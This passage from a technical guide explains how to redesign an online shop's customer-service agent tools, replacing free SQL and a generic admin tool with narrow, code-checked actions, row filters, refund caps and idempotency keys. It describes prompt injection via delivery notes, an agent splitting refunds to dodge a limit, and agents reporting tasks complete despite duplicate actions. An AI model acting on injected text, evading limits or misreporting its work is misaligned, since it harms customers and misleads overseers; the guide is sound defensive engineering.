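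Nixon worries less about attacks than about valid queries that return wrong answers. In Nixon's view, security policies can mostly prevent an agent from dropping a table, and a dropped table would at least be noticeable. Wrong answers are a serious problem distinct from injection, because they can occur without an attack. Limiting the agent to approved views doesn't prevent them.

There is good evidence that these quiet errors are common in business analysis. *EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark whose questions depend on company documents, classified failed queries by their main error. A wrong filter accounted for 54.6% of them, a wrong scope (such as the wrong reporting period) for 14.4%, and a wrong aggregation (such as an incorrect sum or average) for 10.0%. Syntax errors were rare enough to go into the "other" category. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of joining two tables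 on a column that appears in both but holds, say, account numbers in one and service identifiers in the other. The agent's explanation may not reveal the error either. According to *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), an agent can say it excluded trial accounts when its query included them.

Better models have reduced the errors that are easy to notice. The search company Elastic reports in *Building effective database retrieval tools for context engineering* that syntax errors in queries written in its own language fell from about 28% to 4% when it moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But choosing the right filter may require information that the database doesn't contain. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave three models 100 questions about a retail dataset, with one attempt at each. With only the table and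 column definitions, the models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly. Adding a short document that explained the business rules, such as whether "sales" means online sales or all sales, raised this to about 68%.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions. They also cite a test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which GPT-5.3-Codex answered 84.1% of questions correctly with free SQL and 100% through a query layer with agreed definitions. When models using the query layer failed, they usually refused to answer, which is much easier for a user to deal with than the confident wrong numbers produced with free SQL.

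A model can also write different queries for the same question. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) had each model translate ten questions into SQL 50 times. On one question, most models were right every time, but at least one model was right only 60% of the time. A developer who tested that model once could easily conclude that it worked.

Vendors disagree about how serious this is. In *What's new with Databases*, Krishnamurthy and Pai (2026) announced tools for Google's databases that they say write SQL with "near-100%" accuracy, but they don't describe the test. Microsoft is promoting an alternative to model-written SQL. Both could be right about different questions, because accuracy depends heavily on the data and the quality of its documentation.

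A current model would rarely get a single order lookup wrong, since it is much easier than calculating revenue by region. The shop should replace execute_sql mainly to limit what the agent can access. For an agent that writes sales reports, accuracy could matter more.

### Microsoft's query builder

Data API builder is a free, open-source program that sits between a database and the applications that use it. Its configuration file lists the tables, views and stored procedures (routines saved in the database) that applications may use. Each one is called an entity. Versions 1.7 and later include SQL MCP Server, which offers these entities to agents. According to Microsoft, the server is designed not to accept SQL from a model.

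Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* describes seven tools. One lists the available entities; four create, read, update and delete records; one runs stored procedures; and one calculates totals and averages. An agent normally starts with describe_entities, which returns names and descriptions from the configuration file without querying the database. It can then call read_records with an entity, a list of fields, a filter, a sort order and a maximum number of records.

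In Nixon's example, the agent requests five records from an entity called SeriesActors, with the filter `Series eq 'Star Trek: Voyager'`. The server turns this into a SELECT statement for the actor and series columns, sorted by actor and limited to five rows. The statement has a placeholder for the series name, which the server sends separately as a bound value.

The same request always produces the same SQL, so a team can test the server's translation. The model can still request the wrong series, and the server will translate that request correctly. The read_records tool can't join tables, so Microsoft recommends preparing a view or stored procedure for questions that need data from more than one table.

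The server can restrict rows as well as columns. Microsoft's *Configure database policies for row-level filtering* includes an example that would suit the shop:

```
@item.customerId eq @claims.userId
```

A claim is a piece of information about the user in a login token. When a request arrives, the server replaces `@claims.userId` in the condition with the user's identifier from the token, then adds the condition to the query. An agent that asks for every order in the database therefore receives only the orders of the customer it is serving. If the token doesn't contain the claim, the server rejects the request.

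However, all seven tools are on by default, including delete_record, and agents can access every entity unless the developer excludes it. The sample configuration in Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) lets users who have not signed in perform every action on a customer table. Version 2.0 can also build its configuration by inspecting the database each time it starts. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Data API builder version 2.0 (March 2026)* (2026), the software then exposes every object that matches patterns the developer has defined. A table added later could therefore become available to the agent without anyone deciding that it should.

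A team that wants fixed queries can turn off the built-in tools and register stored procedures as named tools, a feature that Microsoft's documentation labels a preview. The row policies above don't apply to stored procedures, so a procedure that returns orders would return anyone's orders unless its own SQL checks the customer. On SQL Server and Azure SQL, the software has a setting, off by default, that passes the user's claims to the database before each query, and Microsoft shows a procedure that uses those claims to filter its results.

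### Google's fixed queries

MCP Toolbox for Databases, an open-source project from Google, reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and supports more than 40 databases. It comes with prebuilt generic tools, including one that runs any SQL on a PostgreSQL database. Google's *Tools* says these generic tools are usually safe only when a developer is involved, for example during prototyping, and calls letting a model run arbitrary queries in production "highly dangerous". Google recommends custom tools for production.

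The developer defines a custom tool in a configuration file by giving it a name, a description, a SQL statement and a list of parameters. Google's example, search_flights_by_number, accepts an airline code and a flight number and returns at most ten flights. The developer can also restrict each parameter to a list of permitted values, or set a minimum and maximum for numbers.

An authenticated parameter is one that the model can't fill in. The Toolbox takes the value from the user's login token, so a tool like search_flights_by_user_id can return the user's own flights without letting the model choose the user. The shop needs this protection against stolen order numbers.

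Template parameters bring back much of the risk. The Toolbox inserts them into the SQL text before the database parses it, which lets a tool accept table or column names. Google warns that they are open to SQL injection and recommends a list of permitted values. But its sample tool for reading columns from a table has no such list for the table name, so a developer who copied it would have a generic tool, despite its specific-sounding name.

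Both products can therefore support wide or narrow designs. A team that installs one still has to check which tools it exposes and who supplies each value.

### The shop's two queries

The shop replaces execute_sql with two tools, get_order and list_my_orders. In the Toolbox, the definition of get_order could look like this, assuming that the login token stores the customer's number in a field called "sub":

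```yaml
kind: tool
name: get_order
type: postgres-sql
source: shop-db
description: Look up one of the signed-in customer's orders.
statement: |
  SELECT o.order_id, o.placed_on, o.status, o.total,
         o.delivery_address, o.tracking_number,
         i.product_name, i.quantity, i.unit_price
  FROM orders AS o
  JOIN order_items AS i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
  WHERE o.order_id = $1 AND o.customer_id = $2
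  ORDER BY i.line_number
  LIMIT 50
parameters:
  - name: order_id
    type: integer
    description: The order number
  - name: customer_id
    type: string
    description: Filled in from the customer's login
    authServices:
      - name: shop-login
        field: sub
```

The model supplies only order_id. If that ID belongs to another customer's order, no row meets both conditions in the WHERE clause, and the query returns nothing. The agent should then tell the customer that it can't find that order on their account. It should give the same answer whether or not the order exists, so that nobody can use the replies to discover valid order numbers.

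The other tool, list_my_orders, takes no input from the model at all. Its single parameter is the customer's number from the login token:

```sql
SELECT order_id, placed_on, status, total
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $1
ORDER BY placed_on DESC
LIMIT 20
```

Suppose the shop's database has 480 columns across 40 tables and holds 200,000 orders. Replacing the general query tool with specific questions greatly reduces what the agent can reach through its database tools.

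| | execute_sql | get_order and list_my_orders |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 40 | 2 |
| Columns the agent can read | 480 | 9 |
| Orders the agent can read | 200,000 | The signed-in customer's |
| Operations | Read, insert, update, delete | Read |

The queries use three more columns to match and sort rows, but don't return those columns. Neither query returns the delivery note, where the attacker in the earlier example hid an instruction. A customer could still put an instruction in the delivery address, but it would now reach only an agent already talking to that customer, who could type the same words into the chat.

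Leaving out columns and rows also keeps the agent's context window from filling up. Elastic recommends limiting the number of results a tool returns, the number of fields in each result, and the length of each field. It suggests returning about 10 to 20 results. But a limit that is too tight can leave out data the agent needs to call other tools, such as the tracking number for the courier's track_parcel tool.

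A row limit can also cause wrong answers. If an order contained 60 products, get_order would leave out ten of them, and the agent might tell the customer that they never ordered one of those ten. The shop should set the limit above its largest order or have the tool also return the total number of items. It should also state in the description of list_my_orders that the tool returns only the 20 most recent orders. The agent can still look up an older order by its number.

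A row limit does little to prevent data theft when an agent can make repeated calls. Microsoft's read_records tool returns a marker for requesting the next page, so an agent with access to every customer's orders could eventually read them all. The condition on customer_id in the shop's queries prevents this.

Taking the customer's identity from the login doesn't work for customers who checked out as guests. They have no account, so the agent can't look up their orders and has to send them to a member of staff. The shop could verify guests separately, for example with a code sent to the email address on the order, but the software that checks the code should run outside the model.

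### Finding the questions worth building

The team can use the execute_sql log to find out which queries the agent needs. They replace the values in each query with placeholders, so that lookups of order 1041 and order 2377 become the same template, and then count how often each template appears.

A small share of templates usually accounts for most queries. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) found that the most common 13% of templates covered 90% of the queries it studied, and that the common ones tended to be simpler. But 40 templates covered only about 30%, and the paper concluded that covering the vast majority would take a few hundred. Its database designs came from research benchmarks and a public collection, so a single company's figures could be quite different.

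The team can cover a few hundred templates with fewer tools. For example, an agent might write separate queries for an order's status, delivery address and contents, but get_order returns all three. The team should therefore group templates by the customer's question, which means reading the conversations alongside the queries. As with the inventory, it should also check the result against the agent's list of tasks.

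Suppose the shop's log contains 10,000 queries that read data. Of these, 6,200 look up one order and 3,100 list a customer's orders. Another 400 only look up table and column names, which the agent won't need once it stops writing SQL. The remaining 300, or 3%, cover subjects such as gift-card balances and old discount codes.

Before switching over, the team can run the new tools on a sample of the logged questions and compare the answers with the old ones. Where they differ, a person should check which is right, because the old query may have contained one of the quiet errors described above. The team can also create database indexes for the two new queries, since it knows in advance which columns they search. It couldn't do this reliably for free-form SQL, where any question might produce a slow query that affects everyone using the database.

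For the remaining 3%, the agent can explain that it doesn't have the information and pass the conversation to staff. The shop should record these questions and build a tool for any that keeps coming up. A gift card balance lookup, for example, would need only one more short query with the same condition on the customer.

In Elastic's experience, developers can't anticipate every question, and agents need a general search tool alongside the specialised ones. That is reasonable for employees exploring their own company's data, and some evidence suggests that free querying can work better for open-ended tasks. But if the shop kept execute_sql for the remaining 3% of its questions, an attacker could use it in any conversation. It would be safer to allow free SQL over views that contain only the signed-in customer's records, although the agent could still misread them.

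The shop decides that staff can handle the 300 questions, and it deletes execute_sql. Address changes and refunds still go through admin_request, and some of its endpoints may return customer records that the new queries leave out.

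## Replacing an admin tool with business actions

The shop's agent can now look up orders through two narrow queries, but it still makes every change through admin_request and can email anyone through send_email. These tools need more care than a query, because a wrong call can pay out money or send a message that nobody can take back.

### Collecting and naming the changes

The team starts with the changes people ask for. Suppose the log holds 4,000 calls to admin_request, all to three endpoints, which update orders, create refunds and cancel orders. The team sorts these calls by what the customer wanted, as it did with the queries. One tool per endpoint would be quick to build, but the update tool would then accept 25 fields, including the price and the payment status.

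| What the customer wanted | Calls | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A different delivery address | 1,900 | Update order |
| Money back | 1,300 | Create refund |
| To cancel an order | 640 | Cancel order |
| Something else, such as a gift message or a corrected name on an invoice | 160 | Update order |

The developers had left cancelling off the list of the agent's jobs because they thought of it as a kind of refund. The team adds it as a separate job because the warehouse has to stop the parcel. Staff will handle the other 160 requests. That leaves three changes for the agent to make, which the team names after the customer's intent: change_delivery_address, request_refund and cancel_order.

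Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* similarly recommends building a few tools around important workflows, and describes tools that merely wrap existing endpoints as a common error. For example, a developer could replace `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event` with `schedule_event`, which finds a free time and books it. Anthropic recommends this for performance reasons, because tools that return long lists fill up the model's context window.

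IBM also gives security as a reason to use narrow tools in its guidance for developers who build agents on its Orchestrate platform. It compares two tools, odata_create(entity_set, payload) and create_purchase_order(vendor, items, amount). OData is a standard for web interfaces to data. With odata_create, the model has to work out which type of record to create and which fields make a valid order, and it could also create any other type of record. With create_purchase_order, a developer has settled those questions in code. IBM suggests showing the agent only the business action, which calls the generic tool internally. The shop can do the same, so it doesn't have to rebuild its admin interface.

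A better name alone doesn't limit what a tool can do, so the limits have to come from its inputs and code. Without those limits, a tool called create_purchase_order could still order a million euros' worth of goods from an unknown vendor.

### Choosing the inputs

Where possible, a tool's inputs should make invalid requests impossible to express. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool), which allows a call that sets a light to on and off at once. A single input with two options prevents this. OpenAI also recommends leaving out any input the code already has. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, submit_refund() needs no inputs, because the code can supply the order number. For the same reason, the shop's tools take the customer's identity from the login.

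A tool can act on the wrong item if its target is set by an earlier call. IBM warns against pairs such as `set_active_project` followed by `archive_current_project`. If another process changes the active project between the two calls, the agent archives the wrong one. The shop's agent has no menu and may discuss several orders in one conversation, so each of its tools takes an order number.

| Tool | Inputs from the model | What the code requires |
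|---|---|---|
| request_refund | Order number, amount, one of four reasons | A delivered order, with enough money left to refund |
| change_delivery_address | Order number, number of a saved address | An order the warehouse hasn't packed |
| cancel_order | Order number | An order the warehouse hasn't packed, and the customer's confirmation |
| send_order_update | Order number, one of four kinds of update | An email address on the order |

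Addresses are difficult because people naturally type them as free text. If change_delivery_address accepted any text, an injected instruction could send an €800 order to a thief, which would cost the shop far more than a small refund. The tool therefore accepts only the number of an address that the customer has saved. For a new address, the chat window shows a form that goes straight to the shop's software and gives the agent the number of the saved entry. A manipulated agent can still pick the customer's old flat, but it can't pick the thief's. (If the thief has the customer's password, they can fill in the form themselves, and no design of the agent's tools will prevent that.)

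The code for send_order_update finds the recipient from the order and fills in a template. Fixing the recipient stops a manipulated agent from emailing customer data to a stranger. The template stops it from sending the customer a convincing fake payment request from the shop's real address. At worst, it can send a true but unnecessary update. The agent can't explain an unusual problem by email, but that matters little when it can explain the problem in the chat.

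### Putting the rules in code

The shop could write its refund rules in the system prompt and trust the model to follow them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how well this works on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent has a written company policy. The agent used gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model. With the policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of its state-changing calls in the airline tasks and 30.8% in the retail tasks broke a rule that the researchers had encoded for checking. When code checked every call first, the rates fell to 2.6% and 6.9%.

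The airline baseline depends on how one reads the policy. If a customer's confirmation can cover several changes, the baseline falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. Task success in the airline domain rose with the checks, even though the agent made 116 state-changing calls instead of 353. This suggests that the code didn't simply stop the agent from working.

Code will enforce a rule even when the rule is wrong. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the policies into rules. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer had authenticated. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for defects like these. The researchers also replayed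 finished rules over recorded conversations. In a domain they used for development, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in conversations where the agent had succeeded. The shop can run the same test on its 4,000 logged calls.

Some rules depend on what the customer said, so checking a tool's inputs isn't enough to enforce them. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two thirds of the airline requirements in τ²-bench are like this, including getting explicit confirmation before a booking. When guards written in code checked only a call's inputs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all four attempts fell from 72% to 58%, mostly because the guards blocked legitimate changes. GPT-5.4's share rose from 46% to 52%. Using a second model that read the whole conversation worked better, raising the shares to 78% for Claude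 and 58% for GPT-5.4.

A second model can also make mistakes, and an attacker's text can reach it. The shop has only one rule of this kind and can enforce it more simply. When the agent calls cancel_order, the chat window shows the customer a button and the code waits for a click, so no model has to interpret whether a reply like "yeah, go on then" counts as consent.

The code has to check its conditions when the action runs, because the agent's information may be out of date. An order that was waiting in the warehouse when the agent called get_order may be on a van two minutes later. But some changes don't matter, as Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. In their example, an agent has read that a data snapshot is eligible for promotion. A routine audit update and a failed validation both give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation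 makes promotion unsafe. A tool that refuses whenever the version has changed would block promotion in both cases. The shop's code should therefore check whether the warehouse has packed the order and ignore an added gift message.

### Making repeats harmless

Suppose the agent asks for a €12 refund and the request times out. The request may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or the shop may have paid and the reply got lost. Setting an address is naturally idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, but paying a refund is not.

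A careful agent will check whether the refund went through before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how much this helps, using nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email. Six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when only the reply had been lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way.

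Better models can't fix this by checking more carefully, because the agent finds no refund whether the request is still in transit or lost. If it tries again, it pays twice when the first request was only delayed, and if it doesn't, the customer gets nothing when the request was lost. Li proves that no strategy based on checking alone can avoid both errors unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Waiting helps if that time is short. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking completed 84% of tasks without a duplicate.

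An idempotency key can prevent these duplicates. The caller attaches a unique label to the request, and the service acts on each label at most once, returning the original result if the label arrives again. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write that wasn't already idempotent accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it on a retry, so ordinary code should create the key instead. The shop also shouldn't rely on the agent to report duplicates, since Li's agents reported the task complete in 90% of the episodes that contained one.

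The code can build the key from the request's own contents. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes this formula:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is a period such as ten minutes. The bucket lets a customer make the same request again later, but a retry can fall into a different bucket from the original request. If the agent sends a request at 10:09 and retries at 10:11, the two requests get different keys, so the shop pays twice.

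The shop leaves out the time and uses the order number, amount and reason. This causes the opposite error in rare cases. If a customer reports one broken €12 mug today and an identical one from the same order tomorrow, the code treats the second report as a repeat. The tool returns the date of the earlier refund, so the agent can notice the mix-up and pass the customer to staff.

### Writing errors the agent can act on

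When a tool refuses a request, its error message should tell the agent what it can do instead. IBM recommends a structured error with a code, a message, the field at fault and a hint for correcting it. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how much the hint matters by making a tool call fail mid-task and giving five OpenAI models different error messages. The models could call the task's tools but had no terminal or browser.

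| Failure | What the message contained | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | The cause | 82% |
| Expired login | The cause and a terminal command to run | 45% |
| Expired login | The cause and the name of the login tool | 84% |
| Rate limit | The cause | 5% |
| Rate limit | The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| Rate limit | The cause and the call to repeat | 88% |

The terminal command would have helped a human developer, but agents that couldn't run it mostly gave up, even though they had a login tool. GPT-6 Astra recovered in only 6% of attempts. Messages like this are common because so many tools are wrappers for interfaces that developers use. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 116 official MCP servers in which 92% implemented their tools as bare wrappers. When the agent had made the mistake itself, such as leaving out a field, the message's wording hardly affected recovery.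 The 88% is probably too high for real rate limits, because the repeated call worked immediately in the test.

If an order is already packed, change_delivery_address could return "The warehouse has packed this order, so its address can no longer change. Call get_order for the tracking number." The agent can act on this hint because it has the get_order tool.

A helpful message can also show the agent a way around a rule. If the agent reads that refunds above €50 need a member of staff, it may try to help a customer owed €120 by making three smaller requests. The shop therefore applies its €50 limit to the total of all automatic refunds on an order.

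### The refund tool in full

The name request_refund reflects that the agent asks and the code decides. This is the definition the model receives:

```json
{
  "name": "request_refund",
  "description": "Request a refund on one of the signed-in customer's orders. The shop pays small refunds automatically and sends larger requests to staff. Money always goes back to the original payment method.",
  "strict": true,
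  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Order number from get_order or list_my_orders"
      },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 50000,
        "description": "Amount in euro cents, so 1250 means 12.50 euros"
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
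        "enum": ["damaged", "missing_item", "wrong_item", "not_as_described"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The shop's software checks each call against this definition and then runs the following code, which never enters the model's context. The session comes from the customer's login.

```python
def request_refund(order_id, amount_cents, reason, session):
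    with refund_lock():  # decide one refund at a time
        order = find_order(order_id, session.customer_id)
        if order is None:
            return error("ORDER_NOT_FOUND",
                         "This account has no such order. "
                         "Call list_my_orders for its order numbers.")

        key = f"refund-{order_id}-{amount_cents}-{reason}"
        earlier = find_refund(key)
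        if earlier:  # a repeat, so pay nothing more
            return earlier

        if order.status != "delivered":
            return error("NOT_DELIVERED",
                         "Only delivered orders qualify for a refund. "
                         "Call get_order to check the status.")

        remaining = order.paid_cents - order.refunded_cents
        if amount_cents > remaining:
            return error("AMOUNT_TOO_HIGH",
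                         f"This order has {remaining} cents left to refund.")

        automatic = (
            order.auto_refunded_cents + amount_cents <= 5_000
            and auto_refund_count(session.customer_id, hours=24) < 3
            and auto_refund_total(hours=24) + amount_cents <= 200_000
        )
        status = "approved" if automatic else "sent_to_staff"
        return save_refund(key, order, amount_cents, reason, status)
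```

The function records a decision but doesn't move money. A separate program pays the approved refunds and sends the payment company the same key on every attempt, so a timeout there can't cause a second payment either. The one-cent minimum is also a security measure, because a negative refund would lower the day's total and make room for more refunds.

### The most a hijacked session can cost

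The last three conditions in the code limit automatic refunds to €50 each, three per customer per day, and €2,000 per day for the whole shop. An attacker who controls every tool call in a conversation can make the shop automatically pay at most 3 × €50 = €150 in a day, and can reach that maximum only if the customer has three delivered orders of at least €50 each. Opening more conversations for the same customer doesn't help, because the code counts refunds per customer.

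If the attacker controls sessions belonging to n different customers, the worst daily loss is:

L(n) = min(€150 × n, €2,000)

Thirteen customers would bring the loss to €1,950, and the fourteenth would bring it to the €2,000 ceiling, where it would stay even with a thousand customers. With admin_request, a single session could have refunded all 200,000 orders in the database, or €12 million if the average order is €60.

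This calculation doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, and it depends on some details of the code. The code applies the limits to the previous 24 hours because, if they reset at midnight, an attacker could take €2,000 just before midnight and another €2,000 just after. The lock matters because several calls can arrive together. Without it, the code could check ten €50 requests against the same €1,950 already paid, approve them all, and bring the total to €2,450.

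The loss also grows the longer an attack goes unnoticed. A week-long attack could cost €14,000, so the shop should alert a person well before the total reaches the limit. The limit covers only automatic refunds, and staff might still approve a fraudulent request. It also doesn't cover cancellations, which return the full price of an order, so the shop refunds a cancelled order only after the warehouse confirms that it has kept the goods.

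Once the shop reaches the ceiling, every refund waits for staff, including those for honest customers. An attacker with 14 accounts could cause this on purpose. The team can use the log to choose the ceiling. If the 1,300 refunds were spread over three months, the agent paid about 14 a day, or less than €300 at an average of €20 each. A ceiling of €2,000 would allow nearly seven times the normal amount.

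### How much one action should do

Cancelling an order involves stopping the parcel, putting the goods back in stock and refunding the payment. The shop could build a separate tool for each step or one tool that does all three. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem*, a summary of a 2026 talk by Sam Partee of the tool vendor Arcade.dev, argues for one tool. Partee said that benchmarks show a failure rate above 50% for tasks that need six or more calls in a row. If calls are independent and equally reliable, a 50% failure rate over six calls means each call succeeds about 89% of the time, since 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5. At 99% per call, the whole sequence would succeed 94% of the time.

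Current models are probably closer to the second figure. Li's tasks typically required several actions across different services, and one needed about ten. When a request failed without taking effect, agents recovered and completed the task 99% of the time. So the length of a sequence is a weaker reason to bundle its steps than it used to be.

A better reason to bundle the steps of a cancellation is that the agent may not finish them. If it stops the parcel and the conversation breaks off before it issues the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Code can make sure that all the steps happen or keep trying until they do. OpenAI similarly recommends combining functions that developers always call in sequence.

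Smaller models may benefit more from bundling. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides et al., 2026) tested nine local models on the same 81 tasks, such as locking a house for the night, using simulated devices. The underlying functions stayed the same but were divided into different numbers of tools.

| Number of tools | Tasks completed | Inputs filled in correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10, one per operation | 42% | 20% |
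| 4, grouped by type of task | 49% | 40% |
| 2, one for reading and one for control | 42% | 38% |
| 1, for everything | 36% | 26% |

With a single tool, models finished 28.2% of runs without calling it. The largest model had only 20.9 billion parameters, so the differences may be smaller for a frontier model. Each tool in the four-tool design still covers more than one action, and an input selects which one, such as "create" in manage_automation. If the shop had a similar manage_order tool, any agent that could fix an address could also cancel an order unless the code checked each action separately. Merging the shop's tools would also gain little, because its agent has only seven, including track_parcel, and OpenAI and Partee both suggest staying below about 20.

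### When a bundle hides an effect

Bundling is risky when it adds an effect that the tool's name doesn't suggest. On 29 November 2026, an agent at the web company Wbcom Designs used a tool to give ten blog posts new featured images. By default, the tool also deleted the old images, which the posts were still using as banners, so all ten posts had broken images. Dubey (2026), who works at the company, concludes in *AI Agents on Client Sites* that the default was wrong for an agent.

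Human review might not have caught the problem. Dubey explains that a person who approves a plan to "replace the featured image" also approves the deletion without knowing it. The agent had no reason to mention the deletion, because it had accepted a default rather than chosen to delete anything.

To decide whether to split a tool, a team can ask whether a reasonable reviewer might approve one of its effects and refuse another. Cancelling an order and refunding the payment belong together because nobody who cancels an order wants the shop to keep the money. Someone who replaces an image may want to keep the old file, so deletion should be a separate tool, or at least an option the caller must turn on. Wbcom's tools now preview changes before making them, reject uncertain ones and never delete by default.

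### Previews and reversible actions

A preview, or dry run, shows what an action would change without changing anything. When the agent calls cancel_order, the tool first returns the items, the amount the customer will get back and any discount they will lose. The customer sees this next to the confirmation button. The code should generate the preview, since the agent's summary might leave something out.

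Another safeguard is to choose a form of the action that someone can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. The system must have recorded the full earlier state, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside must have seen or acted on the change. An email fails the last condition as soon as the customer receives it. A refund fails too, because the shop can't simply charge the customer's card again.

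The shop's other two tools are easier to make reversible. The code for change_delivery_address keeps the previous address, so the customer can change it back until the warehouse packs the order. After the customer confirms a cancellation, the shop holds the order for 30 minutes before releasing the goods and refunding the payment. During that time, the customer can reinstate the order with one click. Wbcom's tool would be reversible if it detached the old image from its role and left the file in place.

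Restoring an old copy can erase later changes. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else make a later edit, and restored the version from before the agent's change. This erased the other person's work. A method that merged the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. If the shop needs to undo an address change, it should restore only the address, and only if nobody has changed it since.

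### A support desk's 22 tools

Levelbrook's *The Support Tool That Replaced Itself* (2026) describes a system that combines many of these practices. Levelbrook, a software consultancy, built it for an unnamed business software company. About 20 support staff there could read customer records but not edit them. For each edit, they had to interrupt an engineer for 5 to 15 minutes, and the engineer changed the production database during a video call.

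The company had an admin interface with forms, which handled about 60% of cases. The other 40% fitted no predefined form. For example, the wrong company might have signed a contract, and somebody would then have to move three related records as well. Levelbrook decided against giving the model direct database access, because one invented condition in a query could destroy a customer's data.

Levelbrook's solution was an MCP server with tools such as correct_signatory_on_contract and void_and_reissue_line_item, which staff used through Anthropic's Claude Desktop application. The server checked each employee's role on every call. The agent could combine several narrow tools to handle a case that nobody had designed a form for. The first version had more than 40 tools, and Levelbrook found the list much more usable after cutting it to 22.

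The first version also had no previews. Within two days, an employee approved an incorrect change that the model had proposed confidently, and Levelbrook then required previews for every change. Later, an employee asked the agent to fix a contract whose totals looked wrong, and the preview showed that the corrections would take $48,000 off the customer's account. The employee asked an engineer, who found that the data was right and the customer had misread an invoice. This took 90 seconds, and no data changed.

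The preview worked because the employee was suspicious of the number. Levelbrook's sample code also has a weakness: the tool previews by default, but the model can skip the preview by setting an input called dry_run to false on its first call. It would be safer for the preview to produce a one-time code that is released only when the employee confirms. Levelbrook regrets not setting daily limits per employee on destructive tools from the start.

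Levelbrook reports that first-line support passed about 70% less work to engineers. Outsiders can't check this figure because the client is unnamed, and the published article still contains drafting notes, including a heading that ends in "(vague-client framing)". The article also doesn't report how many of the cases that didn't fit any form could be handled with the new tools.

Still, the case suggests that the shop could handle its 160 leftover requests by giving its staff an assistant with more tools, while keeping the customer-facing agent at seven tools. Levelbrook's client could let an agent improvise because a trained employee watched every change, whereas the shop's agent talks directly to customers. The shop switches its agent to the four new actions, then deletes admin_request and send_email.

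## Separating tools that read from tools that write

The shop's agent now has seven tools, and the team has to decide which can run without anyone watching. A read tool only returns data, while a write tool changes something or sends something out. The read tools are get_order, list_my_orders and track_parcel. The write tools are change_delivery_address, request_refund, cancel_order and send_order_update. Each tool fits clearly into one group because the shop built it around one thing a customer wants. A team that later merges tools to shorten the list can easily end up with one that both reads and writes.

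### What the split makes possible

The shop can let the agent look things up freely and ask staff to approve only changes. Its old logs contain 9,300 lookups that get_order and list_my_orders now handle, and a total of 3,840 address changes, refunds and cancellations. Requiring approval for every call would mean 13,140 requests to staff. Requiring it only for changes would cut that number by 71%.

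People are also more likely to read each approval request when there are fewer of them. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from the database provider Supabase, recommends approving every tool call by hand but warns that users will get tired of doing so. According to GitHub, the code editor VS Code skips the permission prompts when a user installs the read-only version of GitHub's MCP server.

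If the shop discovers that the agent is refunding the wrong orders, it can also disable all four write tools at once and let the agent keep telling customers where their parcels are. The shop can also try out a new model on real customers at low risk by giving it only the three read tools, since its worst mistakes would be wrong answers.

Logging and retries become simpler too. For a write, the log should include both the old and new values, so that someone can restore the old one. The shop should still log reads, because after a leak those logs show what the agent saw. If a lookup times out, the software can usually repeat it without the idempotency key that a refund needs.

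### How merging tools can undo the split

Developers commonly shorten a tool list by merging related operations into one tool with an input (often called "action" or "method") that selects between them. This saves tokens because the operations share a description and most of their inputs. For the shop, the merged tool would be manage_order, mentioned earlier, with the actions "view", "change_address" and "cancel".

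Permissions usually attach to a tool's name, so letting an agent use manage_order to look at an order also lets it cancel one. If every call requires approval instead, people have to approve every lookup, and anyone who gets tired of this and clicks "always allow" also approves cancellations.

GitHub has merged many of the tools in its MCP server without mixing reads and writes. It replaced six tools for reading pull requests with one (GitHub, 2025), then merged the tools for issues and reviews two weeks later (GitHub, 2025). In January 2026, it also merged the Projects tools, which manage planning boards.

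| Tool | What its "method" input can select | Does one permission also cover deleting or removing? |
|---|---|---|
| pull_request_read | Six kinds of lookup | No |
| issue_read | Four kinds of lookup | No |
| issue_write | Create, update | No |
| sub_issue_write | Add, remove, reprioritise | Yes |
| pull_request_review_write | Create, submit or delete a pending review | Yes |
| label_write | Create, update, delete | Yes |
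| projects_list and projects_get | Eight kinds of lookup between them | No |
| projects_write | Add, update or delete an item, post a status update | Yes |

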